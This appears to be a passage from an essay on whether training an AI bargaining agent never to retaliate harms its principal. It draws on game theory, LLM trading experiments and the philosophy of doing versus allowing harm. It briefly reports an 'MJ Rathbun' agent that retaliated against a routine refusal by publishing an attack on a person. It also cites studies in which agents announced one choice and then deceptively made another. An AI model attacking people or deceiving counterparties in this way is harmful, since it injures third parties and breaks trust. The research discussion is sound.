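The wholesaler may doubt that Mira would cancel at a loss, so she might have trouble deterring it by herself. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes two ways using an agent strengthens a commitment.

A principal can use an agent to make a commitment believable in two ways. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to its buyer, an agent whose board of directors has authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The other way is to use an agent with its own reasons to be firm. A driver who threatens to sue over an accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has a reputation to maintain in later cases, so its threat is easier to believe. Either way, the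 other party has to be able to see the commitment, or the principal gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game in which the second player gets a payoff of 1 because the first player knows how they will respond and takes advantage of it. The second player can instead hand the decision irrevocably to a third party, whose rewards always favour the response the first player dislikes. The first player then changes course, and the second player receives 5, or 3 after paying the third party 2. Schelling concludes that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent.

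A developer that trains an agent never to retaliate also gives it motives different from its principal's, but this time the difference helps the wholesaler, because Mira might have been angry enough to cancel. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which people who delegated to an autonomous agent could not change course mid-game, so their emotional reactions to other players had less effect. This is useful when anger would lead to a pointless feud, but it removes the principal's protection when a counterparty behaves well because it fears the principal's anger.

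Some evidence suggests that people find a machine's threat more convincing than a person's. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked two samples of the British public and 117 Members of Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Russia had automated the launch. All three studies gave some sign that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, though the results were not consistent. The public also thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the MPs did not. If something similar holds in commerce, an agent that visibly cancels every time might protect Mira better than she could herself, though people might also worry more about mistakes.

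Under a ban on retaliation, Mira's agent can still use one of Schelling's techniques, which is to fix a maximum price and walk away from anything higher. Walking away doesn't punish the wholesaler, because it leaves the wholesaler as it was before the talks. So the policy need not weaken the agent in price negotiations. The agent is more exposed after a deal, when the wholesaler has Mira's money and decides how much flour to put on the lorry.

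Economists later developed Schelling's idea into a theory of strategic delegation, which studies how a principal gains by giving an agent different goals from its own. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, model two competing firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner first decides how much to reward a manager for profit and how much for sales. The managers learn each other's incentives and then compete. Fershtman and Judd find that the owners will almost never tell their managers simply to maximise profit.

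Whether an owner ties the manager's pay to higher or lower sales, rather than to profit alone, depends on how the firms compete. If they choose how much to produce, each owner rewards sales. This makes the manager more aggressive, and a rival who knows this produces less. If they sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner pays the manager to keep sales low. The manager then sets a high price, and the rival raises its own. So a gentle agent can serve its principal well when the other side responds to gentleness in kind. But a wholesaler who cares only about money responds to the restraint of Mira's agent by sending less flour.

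An advantage of this kind can disappear once everyone seeks it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study firms that let learning software decide how much to produce. Suppose their main example is scaled so that each firm earns $100 when both tell their software their true costs. A firm that alone understates its costs makes its software more aggressive and earns $112.50, while its rival earns about $56. When each firm does what is best for it given the other's choice, both understate their costs and each earns $72. An arms race between harsh agents could similarly leave all their principals worse off, which counts in favour of a developer who declines to join one.

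### Repeated dealings

So far, most of the calculations have taken one season at a time. Businesses that expect to deal again have a further reason to behave, and the standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two traders separately decide whether to honour an agreement or cheat. The table gives the first trader's earnings, then the second's:

| | Second trader honours | Second trader cheats |
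|---|---|---|
| First trader honours | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| First trader cheats | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

A trader who cheats earns $100 more in that round, whatever the other trader does. If there is only one round, two traders who care only about money will both cheat and earn $100 each, although they would have earned $200 each if neither had cheated.

Always honouring the agreement does not solve this problem, because a partner who knows about the policy can earn $300 in every round by cheating and leave the honest trader with nothing. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that honours the agreement in the first round and then copies the other trader's previous move, makes cheating costly if there is a good chance of another round.

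Let w be the probability that the dealings continue after each round. Against tit-for-tat, an honest partner can expect to earn 200/(1 − w) in total. A partner who always cheats gets 300 in the first round and 100 in each later one, for an expected total of 300 + 100w/(1 − w). Honesty does at least as well when w is 0.5 or more. The threshold is the same if the partner instead cheats every other round and makes peace in between.

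If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the traders will play ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, the partner can then expect to earn $2,000 by staying honest and $1,200 by always cheating. Against a trader who never retaliates, a partner who always cheats can expect to earn $3,000.

Game theory has a more general result, the folk theorem. Kolumbus and Nisan explain that players in a repeated game can sustain many different outcomes with the right combination of rewards and punishments. The learning software in their study never chooses its actions to reward or punish anyone, so it cannot support cooperation this way.

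Cooperation may not require retaliation. Tit-for-tat cheats back partly to protect itself, since a trader facing another round of cheating earns $100 by cheating and nothing by staying honest. A trader could also stop dealing with the cheat. Suppose that each of them can earn $100 a round elsewhere. The cheat then gets $300 once and $100 a round afterwards, the same as by always cheating against tit-for-tat, so the threshold is again 0.5.

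Leaving does not deter a cheat who can always find another trusting partner, because the cheat can earn $300 from each one in turn. Leaving also fails to deter a wholesaler if a single model acts for most of its customers and keeps accepting short deliveries, because the wholesaler then loses nothing when one of the few careful customers leaves.

### Mistakes, feuds and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when people make mistakes. Suppose two traders both use it and one fails to deliver by accident. The other cheats in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns. Each earns an average of $150 a round instead of $200. This continues until another accident either restores cooperation or leaves both cheating at once. Over a very long run the average is still $150, however rare accidents are.

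Language models can fall into similar cycles. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven openly available models, all from 2025 or earlier, play repeated games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, the agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past. One model cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the previous two rounds, and in 21% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues suggest this is partly because a stray act of cheating provokes a response, and the record of both stays in view, making trust harder to rebuild. Cooperation largely recovered when they replaced the record with an invented history of cooperation.

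A more forgiving strategy can stop a feud without inviting exploitation. Suppose each trader overlooks a third of the other's offences at random and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. An accidental offence then leads to two retaliations on average before the traders make peace. With a 90% chance of another round, a partner still does better by being honest, and this holds as long as the trader overlooks no more than about 44% of offences.

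Mira's agent could be forgiving too. If wholesalers know that it cancels after a random 30% of short deliveries, they deliver in full, because 30% is above the 26.3% threshold. Accidents then cost Mira an average of $82.50 a season instead of $100, and cost an honest wholesaler $60 instead of $200. Partial forgiveness is therefore better for both sides than certain retaliation. Complete forgiveness, if wholesalers know about it, still costs Mira $1,500.

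Retaliation may also escalate. A wholesaler that loses the promotion over an accident may feel wronged and strike back, perhaps by ending Mira's credit. If accidents happened in 5% of seasons, each such feud would have to cost her another $28,000 before a known retaliator was as expensive as a known non-retaliator. At 20%, the figure would be only $5,500. So an agent that often mistakes ordinary conduct for an offence, as the MJ Rathbun agent did with a routine refusal, can easily cost its principal more by retaliating than it saves.

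The wholesaler's losses also count, and Mira may bear some of them. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken punishment discourages useful activities. An honest wholesaler that expects to lose $200 a season through mistaken cancellations may raise its price by that much, which would increase Mira's total cost from $100 to $300. Competition could also reduce the cost of restraint. Wholesalers that expect to gain $1,000 a season by cheating her might offer discounts of up to that amount to win her business, which would cut her loss from $1,500 to as little as $500.

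If competition passes on both amounts in full, the policy costs Mira $200 a season instead of $1,400. The two businesses' combined losses also differ by $200, from $300 with a known retaliator to $500 with a known non-retaliator. If accidents happened in more than about 8.3% of seasons, the two businesses together would be better off with an agent that never retaliated. A developer that cares about counterparties as well as principals might therefore favour the policy even where it expects some exploitation. But the full discount depends on strong competition between wholesalers that all know about the policy, and a small bakery can't count on that.

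### Protection without retaliation

The $1,400 also assumes that Mira has no other workable protection. Leaving, asking for a deposit and inspecting deliveries can each reduce the loss.

Leaving deters the wholesaler only if the wholesaler values Mira's business. Say her account is worth $400 a season in profit and her agent finds another supplier after one short delivery. If the wholesaler would otherwise have kept the account for at least three more seasons, it stands to lose at least $1,200, which is enough to deter it even with accidents in 5% of seasons. The agent would also leave over accidents. If changing supplier costs Mira $300, accidents cost her $90 a season on average, slightly less than with an agent that retaliates. But a wholesaler with a waiting list of customers would lose nothing if she left, and a bakery in a town with only one wholesaler couldn't switch.

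A deposit can protect Mira even when she cannot leave. Schelling observes that two people who don't trust each other may find a third whom they both trust, and let that person hold the stakes. The wholesaler could leave $1,500 with a third party, who would pay it to Mira if the flour was short. The wholesaler's $1,000 gain from cheating would then become a $500 loss. The deposit would still deter cheating as long as the third party paid Mira after at least about 70% of short deliveries.

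If payment is reliable, Mira loses nothing even when there is an accident. An honest wholesaler pays an average of $75 a season for accidents, which it may add to its price. But somebody has to be able to establish cheaply how much flour arrived. If nobody can, a dishonest buyer could claim the deposit after a full delivery, so a sensible wholesaler would refuse to put one down.

Inspection deals with that problem. Polinsky and Shavell point out that paying to reduce mistakes can be worthwhile, because mistakes weaken deterrence. Suppose Mira pays $60 a season to have deliveries weighed before her agent signs for them. Weighing catches 90% of shortages, and the wholesaler then has to make an extra trip, costing $200, to bring the missing sacks. An attempt to cheat would lose the wholesaler $80 on average, so it delivers in full. Mira's total cost, including the few accidental shortages that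 get through, is $67.50 a season. If weighing cost $600 instead, it would still be far better than losing $1,500, but her agent's refusal to retaliate would leave her about $500 a season worse off than she would be with an agent known to retaliate.

Some researchers are looking for ways to make conflict less damaging without giving up bargaining strength. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study binding agreements that change what is at stake so that both sides do better, however the original dispute would have gone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* explores a related idea, adjusting an agent's concerns so that threats against it do less harm. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach needs the other party's agreement, and a wholesaler that already gains $1,000 a season from Mira's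 restraint will expect at least as much from any new arrangement.

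## What experiments with AI agents show about exploitation

The third premise is that some counterparties exploit the principal because they expect no retaliation. A direct test would have two agents trade repeatedly, with one instructed never to retaliate. The other agent would know about the instruction in only half of the runs. The deterrence cost would be the difference in the restrained agent's earnings between the two halves.

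Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI agents built never to retaliate are exploited more. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) used a similar design. The researchers prompted models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, converted these into programs, and matched them against each other in prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. But a cooperative strategy can still punish a player who cheats. The evidence that never retaliating invites exploitation is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from games in which cheating back both punishes the other player and limits one's own losses.

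### What a ban on retaliation would take away

Banning retaliation has no downside if the agent would never have retaliated anyway. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) staged a betrayal to see how an agent would respond. Two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro each chose a quantity to produce each round. Each unit earned 15 minus the total that both produced, so overproduction hurt them both. The agents settled on 3.75 units each, and each earned about 28.1 a round.

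The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625 units, the most profitable way to cheat. The other agent raised its own output to 5. In the next round the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5 as a concession, and the other agent went straight back to 3.75, even though it could have earned more by exploiting it.

By the definition used here, only part of the response was retaliation. Against a cheat producing 5.625 units, the agent would have earned most by producing about 4.7. Raising its output from 3.75 to 4.7 was self-defence, and it reduced the cheat's profit by about 5.3. Raising it further to 5 reduced the agent's own profit by about 0.1 and the cheat's by another 1.8. An agent that never retaliated could still have produced 4.7, which in this game would have been enough to make continued cheating unprofitable. Mira's agent is in a weaker position, because cancelling the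 promotion would serve only as punishment.

Yao and colleagues report a single test of this kind. The agents are supposed to choose simultaneously, yet the paper lists the betrayal and the response to it under the same round, so the timing is unclear. Their prompt for another game told agents to punish exploitation. If the agents in this game had a similar prompt, the retaliation was not spontaneous.

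Models differ in how they respond to cheating. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies, and tended to start by cooperating, respond to cheating and then forgive. But in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen cooperated in every round, whether it kept the same partner or changed partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with changing ones. These figures don't measure how much, if anything, Qwen lost by cooperating. A business that traded through a model like this might have a policy of not retaliating without having planned one.

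### Whether counterparties take advantage

Recent models usually cheat when nobody can respond. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games that reward cheating, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

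On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everybody cheats and 1 is what they earn if everybody cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they played a single round. The average rose to 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. This is what one would expect if the prospect of retaliation deters self-interested agents from cheating, but repetition also lets partners reward each other. Both sides could retaliate, so the experiment does not show what happens when only one side gives up that power.

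GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, still cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games. It averaged −0.13, less than it would have if everybody had cheated, while each of the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. Nobody can retaliate in a single round, so GPT-4o lost by cooperating with players who had no reason to cooperate in return.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the direct test. The researchers trained several openly available models on three two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own earnings. The agents became greedy in all three games and could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that the researchers describe as too cooperative. The researchers also trained agents with a method that accounts for how the other player learns. These agents cooperated with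 cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When the researchers stopped training one of these agents and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent did not learn to exploit it.

This suggests that a counterparty can exploit others without setting out to. A wholesaler could train a sales agent to maximise profit, and the agent could learn from experience which customers' agents put up with short deliveries. GPT-OSS-120B had no instruction against retaliating, though, so its losses don't measure the effect of such a rule.

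Some losses that seem to come from not retaliating have other causes. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which successful strategies gradually replaced unsuccessful ones. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and died out in one tournament. OpenAI's models did worst when matches were likely to be short. In the shortest matches, there was a 75% chance that play would end after each round, so most matches finished before anybody could retaliate, and the models lost because they cooperated at the start, not because they let an offence pass.

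Claude 3 Haiku forgave more readily than the other models in its tournament, but it also responded to cheating and did better than OpenAI's model. The researchers ran each of the main tournaments only once, and all the models are now old.

Another cause of exploitation is believing what other agents announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then chose. They ran 20 trials of ten rounds for each of 126 combinations of game and group.

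The largest losses came in a game where five diners split the bill equally. Each diner earns 3 if they all order the cheap meal and 2 if they all order the expensive one, but each does better individually by ordering the expensive one. A lone Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. Llama ordered the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one.

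Llama could have earned 2 by also ordering the expensive meal, so it failed to protect itself. But the others were not exploiting a known refusal to retaliate. The gap appeared in the first round, before they could have learned how Llama responds to cheating, and they ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama announced. Llama's losses were also much smaller in the other games. Shi and colleagues warn against treating their deception rates as estimates for agents in real use.

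Agents can also lose earnings by signalling that they intend to cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four open models play ten rounds of a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can spend tokens to punish each other. When the agents could signal their intentions, they contributed 71% of what they could, up from 48%, but their average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets of both exploitation and punishment. They do not separate the losses from each, so some of the loss may have come from punishment that a ban on retaliation would prevent. When contributions earned a higher return, signalling led every agent to contribute fully, and earnings rose slightly.

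Other counterparties seldom exploit an agent even when it would be easy. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gave four small models 20 personas, among them a woman who still trusts people after clients cheated her and a man who retaliates when betrayed. Each persona played 15 rounds against a partner built on GPT-4.1 mini, for a total of 160 games. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%, so the partner seldom exploited the personas. But the partner was told only to converse naturally in Portuguese. It was not told to earn as much as possible, or that some of the personas would forgive it.

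These experiments make it plausible that profit-seeking counterparties will exploit agents that don't respond to cheating. They don't show how common such counterparties are in commerce. However, the premise is only that some exist, and the policy can cost Mira money on average even if they are rare. The evidence for the premise is reasonably good, but there is no good estimate of the size of the loss.

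### Contracts, mediators and reputation

The loss also depends on what other protection the agent has. Tewolde and colleagues compared several arrangements that might sustain cooperation:

| Arrangement | Average score (0 = all cheat, 1 = all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| Single round, no safeguards | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with the records of partners' past partners too | 0.23 |
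| Same partner, repeated rounds | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

A contract here is an agreement that players will pay each other depending on what each does. A mediator is a third party that chooses for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everybody can see in advance. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which to use.

Mira's agent could use either arrangement without retaliating. A contract that makes the wholesaler pay Mira for missing sacks works much like a deposit. Reputation is less promising. In theory, a wholesaler that shorts one bakery should fear that others will hear about it, but these models used each other's records poorly and did worse when they had more of them.

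The researchers also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned most. Without safeguards, this drove out more cooperative models such as GPT-4o, but with repeated play, mediators or contracts, it brought cooperation close to its maximum. So competition between agents doesn't have to favour ruthless ones if the rules make cheating unprofitable.

A contract does not protect an agent that uses it badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of only 0.56 under contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting. The experiment also enforced every contract automatically and for free, whereas Mira would have to prove each shortage.

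### Losses that the principal does not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods to test how much an agent's quality matters. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

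Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus made about two more deals each. Over all four runs, where the average price was about $20, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

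The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on selling prices. The instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. With so few participants, the study may have missed a modest effect.

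Project Deal tested the quality of the model, not its willingness to retaliate, so it doesn't show that a ban on retaliation is harmless. Asking for a low price isn't retaliation, and the agents had little opportunity to punish anyone. They traded for colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, in a market that Anthropic did not try to make adversarial.

The experiment is relevant because someone else chose each person's agent, and some people lost money from that choice without realising it. Losses from a lack of deterrence may be even harder to notice. Mira can count the missing sacks, but she has no way to see that a different agent would have secured full deliveries, so she may conclude that she has a bad wholesaler. If so, a developer can't rely on customer complaints to learn about the losses its policy causes.

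### Surrogate goals

Other research tries to make threats less destructive. A surrogate goal gives an agent an extra concern that other people can threaten without hurting the principal. Suppose a wholesaler demands $300 from Mira and says that if she refuses, it will spend $500 on bad publicity that would cost her $2,000. Mira could have her agent care as much about the wholesaler burning $500 of its own money as about the bad publicity. The wholesaler can then threaten to burn the money instead.

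If the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, the original threat costs Mira an average of $640, with $240 in payments and $400 in damage from bad publicity. With the substitute threat, she loses only the $240. The wholesaler gains $140 on average in both cases, so it has no reason to object to the substitute. But it must believe that the agent really cares about the burning money, and the agent may have to resist the original threat slightly more often to give the wholesaler a reason to switch.

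*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests whether language models can behave this way. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or face damaging rumours. A method succeeds if it makes the model as likely to give in to the threat to burn money as it originally was to the ordinary threat.

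The researchers compared four methods:

- The first was a prompt explaining surrogate goals and asking the model to adopt one.
- The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The model learned to answer substitute threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- The third split the task into three separate requests. The model first checked for a substitute threat, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
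- The fourth used the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the intended responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. One test of these used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the model could not reason first. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

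In preliminary trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions to stop this. An agent with that weakness is easy to exploit whether or not it retaliates. The experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. No opponent chose which threat to make, so the experiments don't show whether real counterparties would switch to the harmless threat.

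Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player better off, given some assumptions about how people play related games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries disputing a sea passage. Each can send its navy or just announce a claim, and if both send navies they go to war. They agree instead to write their choices on paper and divide the passage by a rule based on what they wrote. If one writes "navy" and the other "announcement", the first still gets a payoff of 5, but the second gets 2 instead of 0. The rule improves all the other outcomes too, including the one where both write "navy". So both countries gain if they write down what they would otherwise have done.

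Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. A non-retaliation policy is a one-sided promise of this kind. If the wholesaler responds by delivering less than Mira ordered, the policy is not a safe Pareto improvement, because the wholesaler gains and Mira loses.

A surrogate goal would not solve this problem. It limits the damage when someone carries out a threat against Mira, but a wholesaler that quietly delivers less than she ordered has made no threat. It also gives her agent no way to punish the wholesaler. In principle, the wholesaler's agent could have a surrogate goal, and Mira's agent could then deter short deliveries by threatening something harmless. But her agent's policy forbids even that threat. The wholesaler would also have little reason to adopt such a goal, because it faces no threats from Mira's agent.

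## Whether deciding in advance turns an omission into an act

Some counterparties will probably take advantage of an agent that never retaliates. The fourth premise is that Mira's loss then results from the developer's choice, and not only from her agent's failure to act. A quick argument for this premise is that although the agent merely held back, the developer did the harm, because training the agent to hold back was an act.

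We can check this argument against several philosophical accounts of the difference between doing and allowing harm. We need to apply them to both the agent during the dispute and the developer months earlier, because the developer might have done harm even if the agent merely allowed it.

### The agent during the dispute

Nobody can allow a loss they can no longer prevent, so the example must give Mira's agent a chance to act before the flour goes missing. Suppose the wholesaler writes on Monday that Friday's delivery may be a bit light. A threat to end the promotion would still make the wholesaler send every sack, and nothing gentler would work. The agent never threatens, so it only acknowledges the message, and Mira loses $1,500 on Friday.

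Philippa Foot, who started the modern debate in 1967, thinks of a harm as the result of a sequence of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four ways in which, on her account, someone can be connected with that sequence:

- They initiate it if they set it going.
- They sustain it if they keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped.
- They enable it if they remove a barrier that would have stopped it.
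- They forbear to prevent it if they could have stopped it but didn't.

People do harm when they start or sustain a harmful sequence of events, and allow harm when they enable such a sequence or refrain from preventing it. The wholesaler starts the sequence that leaves Mira without her flour. Her agent refrains from preventing it, and so allows the loss.

Foot doesn't think every omission is a case of allowing. An actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. If Mira had hired an agent specifically to keep suppliers honest, its silence might be like the actor's absence, but her agent only buys supplies.

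Warren Quinn looks for a person's most direct contribution to the harm. The person does harm if that contribution is an action, and allows it if the contribution is a failure to act. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. Mira's agent may have spent Monday ordering eggs, but that action helps to explain the missing flour only if it explains why the agent sent no threat. The agent's most direct contribution is its failure to send one, so on Quinn's account too, the agent allows the loss.

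In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard objects that Quinn never explains what makes something an action. Pushing a boulder is clearly an action, but one could also describe it as failing to leave the boulder where it was. This objection causes no difficulty for an agent that sends no threat, but it will cause some for the developer.

Jonathan Bennett holds that a person allows a harm if most of the ways they could have behaved at the time would have led to it, and does the harm if most would not. Almost anything Mira's agent could have written on Monday, from a polite thank-you to an order for yeast, would have left her short of flour, so the agent again allows the loss.

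Quinn has a counterexample to Bennett's test. If Henry keeps completely still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would save Bill. The test implies that Henry does harm by keeping still, though most people would say that he lets Bill die. Bennett replies that a person can do harm by keeping still. Someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and stays there until she suffocates, has not merely let her die. But even if Bennett is right, Mira's agent is not in Henry's position, since it could have done many things without helping her.

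Woollard (2008) argues in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* that, on the best version of Foot's account, people bring about an outcome if and only if their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. In Woollard's later work, this sequence is an unbroken chain of substantial facts, and someone does harm when such a chain leads from their behaviour to the harm. Substantial facts are suited to being part of a sequence, as opposed to conditions that merely let it continue. Positive facts, such as that a boulder rolled down a hill, are substantial, while negative facts, such as that nobody parked a car in its path, usually aren't. Only a negative fact connects Mira's agent with her loss, so the agent allows the loss.

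A negative fact can count as substantial if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. If buyers' agents always threatened suppliers after a message like Monday's, and the whole trade relied on this, an agent's silence might be part of the cause of the shortage, but agents are too new to have such customs. Woollard also counts the absence of some barriers that belonged to the victim as substantial, which matters if Mira's power to deter was already hers.

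So the four accounts agree about the agent, but their verdict excuses it less than it would excuse a human negotiator. Woollard argues in *If This Is My Body* that nothing genuinely belongs to us, even our own bodies, unless we are protected against other people's needs as well as their actions. A laptop isn't really mine if I have to type a stranger's work on it whenever the stranger would gain more than I would lose. People therefore need some freedom to allow harm. An AI agent has no body to keep for its own use, and Mira's agent is there to serve her.

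According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm argues that some reasons against doing harm concern the victim's moral status, which a machine can violate just as a person can. Other reasons concern the agent's personal point of view, and these may not apply to a machine without experiences. A tired human negotiator might say nothing about a short delivery to avoid an unpleasant argument. Mira's agent has no such unpleasantness to avoid, so any excuse for its silence must come from the interests of the people who made it or of the people it deals with.

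### Acting through a machine

Quinn thinks a person who doesn't move can still do harm through an object. In one of his examples, you are on a train, on your way to rescue five people who will otherwise die. A man is trapped on the track ahead. You could stop the train, but freeing him would take too long for you to save the five. You do nothing, and the train kills him. Quinn says you have killed him, because the train was under your control and you wanted it to continue for the sake of the five. If you had failed to stop it for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, you would only have let him die.

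A developer does not want the wholesaler to cheat Mira, so it doesn't meet Quinn's condition about intention. Its position may still seem similar, since it can update or withdraw an agent that is costing her money.

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that control and intention are neither sufficient nor necessary for doing harm, as opposed to allowing it. Suppose a log is rolling towards your enemy, and you could stop it by putting a large stone in its path, but you don't because you want it to hurt him. You may be acting very badly, but you are only allowing the harm. Now suppose your car skids towards a pedestrian and you are too frightened to swerve. You don't want to hit anyone, but if the car hits the pedestrian, you have done the harm. Woollard explains this by saying that we treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. So a developer might still do harm through its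 agent.

However, the train and the car both hit someone, while Mira's agent takes no flour. If we treat the agent as an extension of its developer, then the developer does whatever the agent does. On Monday the agent merely failed to send a threat, so the developer's part was also an omission. The MJ Rathbun agent, by contrast, published an attack on someone. If its operator had directed it to do so, the operator would have done that harm.

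Driverless vehicles show the same difference between what a machine does and what it fails to do. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls a self-driving ambulance that Kamm imagined in 1996. Its makers had to program it in advance either to always give priority to getting dying patients to hospital, even if it hit pedestrians, or to never do so. In a similar case from Woollard, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. Woollard thinks the car must stop, because driving on would be doing harm.

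If the car stops, the passenger dies, and the programmers arranged this in advance. But it would be odd to say they killed the passenger, because what they built is a car that won't save its passenger by running someone over. Mira's agent likewise gives up a way of protecting her for other people's sake. The reason for restraint is stronger in the car's case, since the pedestrian is innocent and would die, whereas a wholesaler that cheats would only lose a promotion. That difference affects whether the developer's choice is justified, but it gives no reason to classify the choice as doing harm.

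### What programmers can be asked to do

Woollard's paper on driverless cars also contains an argument less favourable to developers, about a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An empty driverless car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit them, or drive into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the pedestrians. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene.

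Woollard replies that, if intervening is permissible at all, requiring the car to intervene may not place a demand on anyone. Nobody is inside the car. Its programmers already have to make it respond ethically to such situations, and programming it to intervene requires no more agency from them than programming it not to. Either could be technically harder.

The same is true of Mira's agent. Its developer has to give it some way of responding to a short delivery, whether that is to complain politely, look for another supplier or cancel the promotion. Because the developer is already building the agent, it has less claim to stay uninvolved than a bystander, who would have to give up time or safety to help.

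This argument makes it harder to justify allowing the loss, but it doesn't turn the omission into an act. *The New Trolley Problem* also acknowledges that a requirement to intervene may be too demanding if it exposes programmers to legal risk, or if they cannot make a car intervene in one case without causing unwanted behaviour in others. Both problems could arise with AI agents. A supplier might sue over a promotion that an agent cancelled by mistake, and a model trained to punish suppliers might become vindictive towards other people too.

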